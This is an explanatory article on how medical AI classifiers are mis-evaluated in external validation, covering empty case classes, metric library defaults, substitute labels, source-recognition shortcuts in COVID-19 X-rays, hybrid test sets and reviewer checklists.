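The AUC is also undefined without cases, and scikit-learn's function for it used to stop with an error. According to the release notes, *Version 1.6* (2024), it now returns nan and prints a warning. The function's reference page, *roc_auc_score*, does not mention this situation, so a programmer may first learn about it from the warning. Nobody could overlook the old error, but a nan lets the program continue, and a later step may discard it.

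Two libraries for PyTorch, a popular framework for building neural networks, return a number even when one class is missing. PyTorch's *Source code for torcheval.metrics.functional.classification.auroc* shows that torcheval sets the AUC to 0.5, without a warning, when the true labels are all ones or all zeros. A reader would conclude that the classifier is no better than a coin toss, even if it is excellent. An older version of the documentation for the other library, TorchMetrics' *AUROC*, calls the score "meaningless" in this case, and the function returns 0 with a warning. An AUC of 0 would mean that every case scored lower than every non-case, which is so unlikely that it may prompt someone to look at the data.

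The R package yardstick warns that it detected no "event" observations, its term for cases, and names the missing class. This is clearer than scikit-learn's message about balanced accuracy because it points to the true labels.

scikit-fingerprints, a Python library for analysing molecules, leaves the decision to the user. scikit-fingerprints' *auroc_score* describes a function that runs scikit-learn's AUC calculation and adds a setting for data with only one class. The default is nan, and the user can also choose an error or any number, with 0.5 and 1.0 given as examples. A published AUC of 1.0 could therefore come from a line of code written before anyone collected the data.

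Missing cases can reverse the meaning of the labels. If a programmer doesn't specify which label means "disease", scikit-learn's code for preparing data for scores such as the Brier score picks the largest number in the data. Suppose a hospital codes healthy people as 1 and people with the disease as 2. In a test set without cases, the largest number is 1, so the code treats every healthy person as a case. A model that correctly gives everyone a 2% risk would then get a Brier score of 0.96 instead of 0.0004. Because this error makes a good model look terrible, a team is more likely to notice it than an error that makes a model look better than it is.

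### Classifiers for several diseases

Many classifiers choose among several conditions, but an outside hospital may have patients with only some of them. The overall score can then cover fewer diseases than the classifier is meant to recognize.

Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays into four groups. At the hospital that developed it, recall is 0.94 for healthy people, 0.88 for pneumonia, 0.84 for heart failure and 0.50 for tuberculosis, so balanced accuracy is 0.79. An outside hospital has no patients with tuberculosis, and recall for the other three groups is the same there. scikit-learn's balanced accuracy function averages those three recalls and returns 0.89. The classifier appears to have improved in external validation because the disease it detects worst was absent.

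If the classification report listed all four classes, the same predictions would give a macro-average recall of 0.67 with zero_division set to 0 and 0.92 with it set to 1. The weighted average leaves out tuberculosis whatever the setting, because its support is zero.

Multiclass AUC functions also differ in how they score a missing class. The current torchmetrics documentation, Lightning AI's *AUROC*, gives an example with five classes and four patients, none of whom belongs to the fifth class. The function returns AUCs of 1.00, 1.00, 0.33 and 0.33 for the first four classes and 0 for the fifth.

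| Treatment of the missing class | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Counted as 0, as in torchmetrics | 0.53 |
| Counted as 0.5, as in torcheval | 0.63 |
| Left out | 0.67 |

A paper would report each of these as "macro AUC". The R package yardstick offers the Hand-Till method, which averages the AUCs for pairs of classes. When a class has no patients, yardstick prints a warning that names the class and adds "Computation will proceed by ignoring those levels". This tells the programmer about the omission, but the warning doesn't appear in the paper that reports the average.

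### Averages over folds and hospitals

A similar problem arises in cross-validation, where researchers divide their data into parts, called folds, score each fold using a model built on the others, and average the scores. With 20 cases among 2,000 patients and ten random folds, each fold has about a 12% chance of containing no cases, so on average about one of the ten will have none. This is why scikit-fingerprints returns nan by default for such a fold, which makes cross-validation ignore it.

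Ignoring one fold in ten does little harm, because the other nine contain all the cases. Researchers can also avoid the problem by dividing the cases evenly among the folds.

Ignoring hospitals is more serious, because readers take the number of hospitals as evidence of how widely the classifier works. Suppose a team tests a classifier at five hospitals. The AUC is 0.91, 0.88 and 0.85 at three of them and nan at the other two, which have no cases. pandas, the usual Python library for handling tables, skips nan when it calculates a mean, so the paper may report a mean AUC of 0.88 across five hospitals when only three contributed to it. If the AUC function had returned 0.5 for the other two, the mean would have been 0.73.

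The balanced accuracy function returns a number instead of nan when a test set has no cases. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% at all five hospitals. The function returns 0.775 at each of the three hospitals with cases, but 0.95, the specificity alone, at each of the two without. The mean is 0.845, and every further hospital without cases would raise it.

### What to print instead

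The most useful safeguard is to count the people in each class before calculating anything else, and to make the program stop if a class is empty. A team that decides to go on with only non-cases should print the raw table first:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-cases | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The team can report a specificity of 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 96%. It should write "not estimable (no cases)" for sensitivity, balanced accuracy and the AUC. It should leave out accuracy, F1 and the negative predictive value, because readers will take them as evidence that the classifier finds the disease.

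In scikit-learn, passing the full list of classes and setting zero_division to nan keeps the disease's row in the report and shows its recall as nan. The macro and weighted averages at the bottom still look normal, so the team should not quote them. When someone else has produced the report, the support column is the first place to check for a missing class.

An average over several diseases or hospitals should be reported with the number that contributed to it, such as "mean AUC 0.88 over 3 of 5 hospitals; the other 2 had no cases". A table of raw counts for each hospital lets readers check this and add up the patients themselves.

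## When another disease or another hospital's patients fill the gap

If an external dataset contains no cases of the target disease, a team can count people with a different condition as positive or add cases from another source. Either way, the dataset now contains both classes, so a program that stops when a class is empty will run without warning and report ordinary-looking values for sensitivity and AUC. These values are calculated correctly, but they may provide very little evidence of whether the classifier detects the target disease.

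### Substitute labels

Suppose a team tests a COVID-19 classifier on 1,000 chest X-rays that an outside hospital took before 2020. Of the patients, 300 had some other kind of pneumonia and 700 had healthy lungs. The team counts the 300 as positive. Pneumonia is then a substitute label, a different or broader condition used in place of the target disease.

The table compares two made-up classifiers. D flags inflamed lungs whatever the cause, while E can tell COVID-19 from other pneumonias. Both flag 90% of people with COVID-19 and 5% of people with healthy lungs. D also flags 90% of people with other pneumonias, and E flags 10%. The clinic sees 100 patients with COVID-19, 300 with other pneumonias and 600 with healthy lungs.

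| | D (any pneumonia) | E (COVID-19 only) |
|---|---|---|
| "Sensitivity" on the outside set | 270 of 300 (90%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| "Specificity" on the outside set | 665 of 700 (95%) | 665 of 700 (95%) |
| Balanced accuracy on the outside set | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| COVID-19 cases detected in the clinic | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms in the clinic | 300 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value in the clinic | 23% | 60% |

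With the substitute label, the outside set measures how well a classifier separates sick people from healthy ones. E looks little better than a coin toss because it correctly cleared 270 sick people who did not have COVID-19, and the substitute label counted each of them as a missed case. With the right labels, all 1,000 people are non-cases, and the specificity is 69.5% for D and 93.5% for E. *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (Gichoya, 2020) labelled old X-rays as non-cases and found that a well-known model, COVID-Net, raised false alarms on 55.3% of one collection and 23.4% of another.

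A broader label, such as "abnormal", causes a similar problem even if it includes some people with the target disease. Let q be the share of the "abnormal" group who have the target disease, Se the sensitivity for that disease, and F the share of the other abnormal people whom the classifier flags. Then

reported sensitivity = q × Se + (1 − q) × F

Suppose 15 of 300 abnormal patients have the target disease, so q is 5%, and the classifier flags 270 of the 300. The reported sensitivity will be 90%, whether the classifier flagged all 15 target cases and 255 of the other 285 patients, or none of the 15 and 270 of the others. Its sensitivity for the target disease could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, and the only way to find it is to count how many of the 15 the classifier flagged.

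Testing on an early or precursor stage of the disease can make a classifier look either worse or better than it is. A team might test an Alzheimer's classifier on people with mild cognitive impairment, a milder loss of memory that sometimes precedes the disease. Their brain scans usually show less damage, so the classifier may do worse on them than it would on people with Alzheimer's. It may also flag many people who will never develop the disease, and those results would count as correct because everyone with the impairment is labeled as a positive case.

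#### Two published label mappings

*Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* concerns acute heart attacks. Its researchers used a public database of 21,748 electrocardiograms for what they call a form of external validation. They took the database's aggregate class "MI", for myocardial infarction, as the outcome, which made 25.1% of the recordings positive. An electrocardiogram can show the scar of a heart attack years later, and the name "MI" does not distinguish old heart attacks from new ones. A model could therefore do well on this label by recognizing scars, which is of little use to an emergency doctor deciding whom to treat now. The researchers also adjusted the model on the outside data before testing it, so they tested their training method rather than a finished classifier. But they state openly that they used "MI" as the outcome, so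 readers can judge that choice.

Labels can also differ between combined datasets. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) used three collections of breast X-rays in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*.

| Collection | Source | What counts as positive |
|---|---|---|
| NLBSD | A Canadian screening programme, 5,997 exams | Radiologists found the exam suspicious |
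| CBIS-DDSM | Scanned film, 1,644 cases | A biopsy confirmed an abnormality, benign or malignant |
| CMMD | Digital images from 1,775 patients in China | A biopsy confirmed an abnormality, benign or malignant |

The best model had an AUC of 0.737 on women from the screening programme. That figure measures how well the model predicts a radiologist's suspicion. Many suspicious exams turn out not to be cancer, so the AUC for cancer could be higher or lower.

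### Borrowed cases and recognizing the source

The other way to fill the gap is to borrow cases of the target disease from another hospital. Suppose a team has 900 people without the disease from hospital B and adds 100 cases from hospital A. A program that can only tell the two hospitals' images apart could flag everyone from A and clear everyone from B, which would give it perfect sensitivity, specificity and AUC. If hospital A then used the program, it would flag every patient, including those without the disease.

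A less extreme mixture gives a smaller advantage, which is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of the cases that come from hospital A and b the share of the non-cases that come from there. The program gives A's patients the higher score. In a random pair of one case and one non-case, it ranks the case higher if the case is from A and the non-case from B, which has a probability of a × (1 − b). If both come from the same hospital, the scores tie and the pair counts as half. Adding these up gives

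AUC from recognizing the hospital alone = (1 + a − b) / 2

A classifier that uses only the patient's hospital, and gives higher scores to patients from hospital A, can still separate cases from non-cases if A supplies more of one group than the other. When A supplies half of each group, the AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. When A supplies 80% of the cases and 20% of the non-cases, the AUC is 0.8. When it supplies all of the cases and none of the non-cases, the AUC is 1.

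*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) shows the effect in real data. The researchers pooled chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, one of which had a much higher pneumonia rate than the other. A model that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861. By the formula, the hospital with more pneumonia must have supplied a share of the cases 72 percentage points larger than its share of the non-cases. A neural network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 among patients of one hospital and 0.733 among patients of the other. Much of the pooled AUC came from pairs in which the case was from one hospital and the non-case from the other.

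### The COVID-19 chest X-rays

Early in 2020 nobody had a large collection of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients, so researchers gathered images from journal articles and websites and compared them with images of people without COVID-19 from older public collections. Many reported excellent results. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes a model with 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 images from one repository and 50 healthy ones from another. The healthy images were children's X-rays, so a program that could tell children from adults might have done just as well.

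#### X-rays without lungs

Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could succeed without visible signs of the disease. They took images from three large public collections and from the main COVID-19 repository, which then held 144 frontal X-rays. They shrank each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side and covered the middle with a 300-by-300-pixel black square, which hid most of the lungs. Then they trained AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, to identify each image's collection.

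Using only the edges of the images, the network distinguished the COVID-19 repository from the three other collections with AUCs of 0.928, 0.987 and 0.993. A COVID-19 detector that reaches an AUC of 0.95 on a mixture of such collections may therefore have learned nothing about COVID-19.

Maguolo and Nanni also tried a stricter design, with the lungs still hidden. They trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from two of the other collections and tested it against the third, which it had never seen. The AUC fell to 0.68, 0.62 and about 0.4, depending on the collection they left out. An AUC of 0.5 would be ideal here, because the images contain almost no information about the lungs. The network labelled nearly every test image as COVID-19, apparently because it had learned what the two familiar collections looked like and classified everything else as COVID-19. They concluded that a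 fair test might be very hard to build from these collections. A team that avoided the problem of recognizable datasets by collecting its own images reported an AUC of 0.80.

#### Markers, shoulders and other shortcuts

While hiding the lungs shows what a network could use, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what networks given the full image actually used. They assembled Dataset I in the same way as the data for the published models, with 408 COVID-19 X-rays from figures and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital as non-cases. Dataset II was meant to be better, with 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 other images all from the region around Valencia in Spain, although from different periods and partly different hospitals.

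Networks trained on Dataset I lost half of their predictive performance when tested on Dataset II instead of on new images from the same sources as Dataset I. Networks trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I than on their internal test, so taking cases and non-cases from the same region had not solved the problem.

A drop like this can have innocent causes, and the researchers checked some of them. Simpler networks did no better. The labels also differed. The Spanish cases were identified by laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs, whereas images in journal articles tend to show obvious disease. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

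They then looked for the parts of the images that affected the output. These included the lungs, but also the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left or right, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. To test the effect of the letters, they swapped them between a COVID-19 image and a non-COVID-19 image. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of disease by about a million for the non-COVID-19 image (a rise of 13.85 in log odds) and reduced them by a factor of about 280 for the COVID-19 image. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. These figures come from one pair of images, but they show how much the letters can affect a network's output.

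DeGrave and colleagues published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Co-author Joseph Janizek explained in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that "worst-case confounding", in which disease and source coincide, lets a system learn to recognize datasets instead of the disease.

An external test set may contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Networks could also predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and shoulder position differed between cases and non-cases in both datasets. Some of the performance that remained on the external test may also have come from such clues. This matters for any borrowed test set, since Dataset II also took its cases and non-cases from separate repositories.

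#### What became of the models

*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published models on COVIDx, a popular dataset that combines public images. All three had AUCs above 0.93 for every class, but they could not tell realistic groups of patients apart on images from a hospital trust.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found no clinically viable radiologic models. The reviewers started with 2,212 papers, studied 62 in detail, and judged 55 of those to have a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Sixteen papers used a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as non-cases, often without mentioning the children's ages. The reviewers also warned about "Frankenstein" datasets assembled from older collections and released under a new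 name. A team can then train on one collection and test on another that contains the same images, believing the test is external.

### Since the pandemic

These studies are several years old, and researchers now understand the problem much better. *Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection*, a 2025 review, considers the early accuracies of 95% to 100% probably wrong, which it attributes to researchers training on some of their test images. It also describes a move towards testing across datasets. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer imaging, gives shortcut learning as an explanation for models that perform far worse at another hospital, and calls independent validation at several centres the minimum standard.

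Practice has changed less than the advice. *Vision and convolutional transformers for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* reviewed 68 studies and found that the vast majority used a single dataset with internal validation only, mostly the same American research cohort, whose participants are predominantly white and highly educated. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) describes a model that separates COVID-19 from viral pneumonia, trained on public images and tested at one hospital. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the model relied on markers, borders or anything else outside the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni had tested for this kind of reliance six years earlier by blacking out the lungs.

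Public chest X-ray collections are still not interchangeable. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers trained several networks on each of four large collections. The best network trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, had an AUC of 0.944 on new PadChest images, but the AUC of PadChest-trained networks fell by about 0.2 to 0.3 on two American collections.

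The mammography study by Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues tested whether borrowed cases are at least useful for training. They kept the screening programme's test set fixed and added cases from the other two collections to the training data. The AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with the Chinese cases, 0.640 with the scanned film and 0.620 with both. At the same threshold, sensitivity fell from 66% to 53–55%, with little change in specificity. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify which collection an image came from. It did so almost perfectly (average AUC 0.9998), even though they had processed all the images in the same way.

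They conclude that the added cases taught the model to detect the source instead of the disease. This fits poorly with their results on mixed sets, which combined non-cases from the screening programme with some of the cases from the other collections. A model that recognized the source should have scored very well there, but the AUCs were only 0.648 to 0.653. Differences in the cases may explain part of the decline, since biopsy collections contain many obvious tumours and few subtle ones. The mixed results also show that borrowed cases do not always inflate a score, though they can, and readers cannot tell from the score alone whether they did.

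### A hybrid test set for mitral valve prolapse

A recent heart study has a milder form of this problem and reports the mixture openly. In mitral valve prolapse, one or both flaps of a heart valve bulge backwards when the heart contracts. It affects 2–3% of people, and doctors usually diagnose it from an ultrasound video of the heart. *Automated echocardiographic detection of mitral valve prolapse and mitral regurgitation* (Ansari, Barrios and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on videos from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The network's AUC was 0.917 on held-out UCSF patients.

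For the external validation, a Houston hospital supplied ultrasound studies from 118 patients, all with the condition. The team had no Houston patients without the condition, so they added 4,068 studies from unaffected UCSF patients whose data had not been used to build the model. They call the result a "hybrid" external validation set.

| | UCSF test set | Hybrid set |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | From UCSF | 118 from Houston |
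| Non-cases | From UCSF | 4,068 from UCSF |
| AUC | 0.917 | 0.835 |
| Sensitivity | 79.7% | 73.7% |
| Specificity | 89.3% | 77.9% |

The abstract describes the AUC of 0.835 as the result in "a geographically and demographically distinct population", but only 118 of the 4,186 studies (2.8%) came from that population. The AUC therefore measures how well the model separates Houston patients who have the condition from San Francisco patients who do not. A Houston cardiologist needs to know which Houston patients have it.

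#### What each half of the result shows

The sensitivity is the most useful number because it depends only on the Houston cases. The model flagged 87 of those 118. Measuring sensitivity is a good reason to include borrowed cases when no others are available.

The specificity was measured only on people from San Francisco, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would raise false alarms in Houston. It is also 11 points lower than in the internal test, though both groups of non-cases came from the same hospital and were about the same age on average. The most likely explanation is a lower threshold. Ansari and colleagues chose thresholds to maximize the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is the square root of their product. If they chose a new threshold for the hybrid set, and the Houston cases had lower scores than the UCSF cases, the best threshold would have been lower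 and flagged more healthy people.

A hospital that installs the model would get the threshold its developers set. A rough calculation, again assuming bell curves of equal width, suggests that at the original specificity of 89%, the sensitivity for the Houston cases would be about 55% instead of 74%. The model would then miss about 53 of the 118 cases instead of 31.

#### Three hospitals behind one AUC

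Unlike the COVID-19 networks, this model could not have learned to associate Houston with disease, because all its training videos, of both cases and non-cases, came from UCSF. The borrowing affects only the test. The remaining risk is that a difference in equipment or technique raises or lowers the scores of all the Houston patients.

Earlier, a drift in every patient's score left the AUC unchanged because the scores of cases and non-cases shifted together. In a hybrid set, only the cases' scores shift. The next table uses the same bell curves to show three versions of Houston that would all produce a hybrid AUC of 0.835, with drift measured in standard deviations.

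| AUC among Houston's own patients | Drift in every Houston score | Hybrid AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.917 | 0.58 lower | 0.835 |
| 0.835 | None | 0.835 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 higher | 0.835 |

The model may rank patients in Houston as well as it does in San Francisco and only need a new threshold, or it may be a poor classifier there. The published figure is consistent with both.

Only 1% of the Houston cases had a separation of the valve ring from the heart muscle, compared with 37% of test patients with prolapse at UCSF, where this feature made the disease easier to detect. This difference may partly explain the lower AUC.

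Ansari and colleagues name the hybrid set as a limitation but argue that random non-cases from a very large pool probably resemble those at another hospital. That is plausible for the patients' hearts but less so for the machines and the people operating them. Non-cases are also easier to find than cases. If 2–3% of people have the condition, most of the ultrasound studies in Houston's archive must show hearts without it, but the team did not have access to them.

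### Making a mixed test set more credible

For a new or very rare disease, the only available cases may come from another country or from published articles, and a team may reasonably prefer a flawed external test to none. Several checks can show how far to trust the results.

#### Predicting the label without the disease

Maguolo and Nanni recommend reporting a baseline with every result on COVID-19 images from mixed sources, namely the score of a model that recognizes only the source. If the baseline has an AUC of 0.95 and the classifier has 0.97, the classifier's score is little evidence that it can recognize the disease.

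The simplest baseline tries to predict the diagnosis without images. The heart attack researchers did this using each electrocardiogram machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) proposes a similar check for mammograms before training begins, using the metadata in each image file. It cites the hip fracture study, in which a model identified the scanner from the X-ray with an AUC of 1.00, and notes that documentation describes a dataset but does not test whether the file reveals the label.

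Researchers can also test for particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applied classifiers that respond to only one image feature, such as sharpness or contrast. These classifiers could separate the COVID-19 images in COVIDx from the others, but could not do so in three collections that medical professionals had compiled. One of these was the Spanish COVID-19 collection. DeGrave and colleagues had combined it with older X-rays, and their networks still found shortcuts in the combined dataset. A failure to find shortcuts this way therefore applies only to the features and dataset tested.

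A network trained to identify the source of whole images may instead be recognizing the disease if all the diseased cases come from one source. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues avoided part of this problem by including two collections that contain only abnormal breasts. The classifier also told those two apart, which the difference between healthy and abnormal breasts cannot explain.

#### Masking the organ

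Covering the diseased organ removes most of the signs of the disease, so a score well above 0.5 on the covered images must come mainly from something else. The mask has to be large and the same shape for everyone, because one that follows the outline of each patient's lungs would reveal their size and shape.

A classifier that scores poorly on masked images may still rely on differences between scanners, because a scanner's grain or contrast affects the whole image, including the organ. Ansari and colleagues removed everything outside the ultrasound beam, such as written annotations, and produced heat maps showing that their network concentrated on the valve. This is some evidence against the cruder shortcuts. But a heat map shows only which parts of the image influenced the network, and Houston's machines may show the valve itself differently.

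#### Cases and non-cases from one place

The best check is to score each hospital separately, as the pneumonia study did when its AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.805 and 0.733. This requires both cases and non-cases from the same hospital. Statistical corrections are a poor replacement when each diagnosis comes from a different source. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods that try to separate the signs of disease from confounding features inside a network. But DeGrave and colleagues point out that a popular family of methods, which make a model ignore the source of an image, cannot work if every case comes from one source and every non-case from another, because the model would have to ignore the diagnosis too.

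A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when all the patients come from a single hospital system, as the hip fracture network did. Matching cases and non-cases by machine, ward and date reduces this risk.

A small number of local patients without the disease can reveal a difference in scores between hospitals. If Houston had also supplied 100 ultrasound studies from people without prolapse, Ansari and colleagues could have compared the scores of those studies with the scores of the 4,068 San Francisco non-cases. The average score of 100 people has a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations, so a drift of 0.6 standard deviations would have been obvious. Until a team has such patients, it can leave out the combined AUC and report sensitivity for the borrowed cases and specificity for its own non-cases separately, naming the hospital for each and using a threshold fixed in advance.

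## Checking that a cohort matches the intended use

A reviewer can find most of these faults before looking at performance figures, by comparing the people in the test set with the people the classifier is for. The checks below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest. Anyone with the published paper can attempt most of them, but the statistical comparison usually needs data on individual patients. If the test set contains no one with the target disease, the remaining checks can only help interpret the specificity.

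| Check | Signs of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the intended use | The paper names a disease but not the patients, the place or the decision |
| 2. Count the cases | Accuracy equals specificity, sensitivity is missing, or the count disagrees with the dataset's own description |
| 3. Read the inclusion rules and the reference standard | A rule removes people with the disease, or a blank record counts as proof of health |
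| 4. Compare severity and alternative diagnoses | The cases are advanced and the non-cases are healthy volunteers |
| 5. Compare the case mix statistically | Predicted risks have a different spread, or a simple model can tell the two cohorts apart |
| 6. Compare equipment, dates and threshold | The laboratory changed its method, or the threshold differs between the internal and external results |

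### The intended use in one sentence

A statement of intended use should name the patients, the place, the point in their care and the decision that depends on the result. For a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, the statement might be "adults with diabetes and no known eye disease, at a routine visit to their family doctor, to decide who should see an eye specialist".

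Each part of the intended-use statement excludes some datasets. Photographs from an eye hospital come from the wrong setting and probably from the wrong patients, because another doctor has already identified most of them as likely to have eye disease. The referral decision also determines who counts as a case. If family doctors refer only people with moderate damage or worse, someone with a single tiny bleed does not count as a case, even though many public datasets would label that image as diseased.

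The decision a test informs also determines which error matters more. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar et al., 2016), which explains a widely used checklist, points out that a test for ruling out a disease needs very high sensitivity, whereas a test for confirming one needs very high specificity. One of its examples is a rule for knee injuries that would let doctors skip the X-ray when a fracture is unlikely. A test set with no fractures would provide no evidence of sensitivity, the property that makes such a rule safe.

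Researchers often don't state a model's intended use. van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings*, cite a review of cardiovascular risk models in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the population the model was for. In the studies that reported a setting, every centre was a specialist or academic hospital. If a paper doesn't state the intended use, the reviewer should write it down from the hospital's plan for the model and judge the cohort against that.

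### Counting the cases

The count should come from the reference standard and concern the target disease itself, so the reviewer should set aside any substitute label. A paper that prints the two-by-two table gives the answer immediately. If it gives only percentages, the reviewer can usually recover the count by rearranging the earlier formula for accuracy:

prevalence = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

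Multiplying the result by the size of the test set gives the number of cases. These made-up results show the patterns to look for:

| Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 90% | 95% | 20% of the people are cases |
| 95% | Not given | 95% | Probably no cases |
| 95% | 0% | 95% | No cases or very few; the software may have filled in the zero |
| 95% | 90% | 95% | No cases or very few; the sensitivity probably comes from another dataset |
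| 95% | 95% | 95% | The formula gives 0 / 0, so any prevalence is possible |

Because of rounding, the method cannot distinguish a cohort with no cases from one with almost none. With two cases among 2,000 people, for example, accuracy and specificity would agree to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. The result is also imprecise when sensitivity and specificity are close together, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

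#### A retinopathy test with four positives

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *General deep learning model for detecting diabetic retinopathy*, trained a neural network on 88,702 retinal photographs from a platform called EyePACS. They then tested it, without further changes, on five public collections. For one of these, DIARETDB1, they report 89 images, an accuracy of 84.27%, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83.53%. The formula gives

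(84.27 − 83.53) / (100 − 83.53) = 0.74 / 16.47 = 4.5%

and 4.5% of 89 is four. The rest of the table follows. The network flagged all four positives and 14 of the 85 negatives, and it cleared the other 71. These counts reproduce the reported accuracy (75 of 89) and the reported precision of 22.22% (4 of 18), so the reconstruction is right.

With only four positives, even a sensitivity of four out of four has a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 100%. A reviewer who stopped here would conclude that the set had almost no cases of retinopathy and that the network's ability to find it had not been tested.

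The dataset's description contradicts this. According to *DIARETDB1*, 84 of the 89 images show at least mild signs of retinopathy and 5 are normal. Four is much closer to the number of normal images than to the number with retinopathy. The same calculation for two of the other collections makes the explanation clearer.

| Collection | Images | "Positives" implied by the results | Images with retinopathy | Images without retinopathy |
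|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIARETDB0 | 130 | 20 | 110 | 20 |
| DIARETDB1 | 89 | 4 | 84 | 5 |
| DRIVE | 40 | 33 | 7 | 33 |

In DIARETDB0 and DRIVE, the implied number of positives equals the number of healthy images, so "positive" in these results appears to mean "no retinopathy". A program that treats the first class in its list as the positive one would produce this pattern.

The training data point the same way. Sensitivity (84.89%) and specificity (85.29%) are so close there that rounding alone lets the accuracy formula give anything from about 70% to 75%. Precision provides a sharper estimate:

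cases / non-cases = precision × (1 − specificity) / (sensitivity × (1 − precision))

With the reported precision of 94.17%, the ratio of "positive" to "negative" images is 2.80, so 73.7% of the images were "positive". In EyePACS, 65,343 of the 88,702 images, also 73.7%, show no retinopathy.

With the labels corrected, DIARETDB1 has many images with retinopathy and almost none without it. The network's sensitivity for retinopathy was about 84% (71 of 85), and the "100%" is its specificity, measured on four healthy images. The dataset's description lists five normal images, but the results imply four, and this discrepancy remains unexplained.

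The swap of sensitivity and specificity matters most for a simpler model that Chen and colleagues built for comparison. On DRIVE, it cleared all 33 healthy images but missed retinopathy in five of the seven diseased ones. Its reported accuracy of 87.5% does not reveal those misses, and its reported sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 28.57% wrongly suggest that it caught every diseased eye but raised many false alarms.

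A reviewer should therefore compare the recovered counts with the dataset's description. If the two counts match the wrong groups, the labels are probably swapped. If they match neither group, the researchers may have used a different subset from the one they describe. Chen and colleagues, for example, list 82 images for a fourth collection, e-ophtha, but report a test on 463.

### Inclusion rules and the reference standard

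A cohort may contain no cases because the disease is absent from the place or because the researchers removed it. The inclusion rules usually show which. Some exclude the disease openly, as when a study recruits healthy volunteers or uses X-rays from before COVID-19 existed. Others exclude it indirectly. For example, a study that uses one hospital's scans will include no strokes if that hospital sends every patient with a suspected stroke to a regional centre. A rule that excludes people who had surgery within a month of the scan can remove most of those with a cancer that surgeons treat quickly.

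Exclusion rules can also remove only the difficult patients. Cohen and colleagues give the example of exercise heart tests, which can look more accurate than they are when researchers leave out patients taking beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart.

Image-quality filters deserve particular attention because many AI systems begin by rejecting images they cannot grade. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), Chen, Lu and Simonetti, statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warn that some of these "low-quality" images may just be hard ones. They recommend a worst-case calculation that counts rejected images as errors. Suppose a retinopathy program flags 80 of 100 images of diseased eyes, clears 10 and rejects 10. Its sensitivity is 89% among the graded images (80 of 90) but 80% in the worst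 case. Advanced retinopathy can cause bleeding inside the eye, which blurs the photograph, so a strict filter could discard the sickest patients and leave a set with few serious cases.

When the data come from hospital records, the fastest test is to look for known patients. Van Maurik and colleagues recommend asking a clinician to list people who should be in the dataset and checking that they are. If a cardiologist names ten patients who had the disease last year and none of them appears, the search that built the dataset missed them, and the population may have plenty of cases.

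The reviewer should then find out how the researchers established each person's condition. If they confirmed the cases by biopsy but identified the non-cases by a blank record, they applied different standards to the two groups, and some of the non-cases may have the disease. Van Maurik and colleagues describe a medical history that reads "Hypertension: -". The dash could mean that the patient's blood pressure is normal, that nobody asked, or that the question did not apply.

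Riley and colleagues recommend choosing a validation dataset with the help of PROBAST, a set of questions for judging studies of prediction models. Several questions concern the outcome, including whether researchers determined it the same way for everyone, whether they did so without knowing the values the model uses, and whether those values are part of the disease's definition. If doctors diagnosed sepsis partly from a blood test that the model also uses, the model will agree with them partly because both relied on the same result.

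### Severity and alternative diagnoses

A cohort with hundreds of verified cases can still be unsuited to the intended use. The reviewer needs to know how severe the disease was in the cases and what other conditions the non-cases had. Cohen and colleagues list both among the results that every study of a diagnostic test should report.

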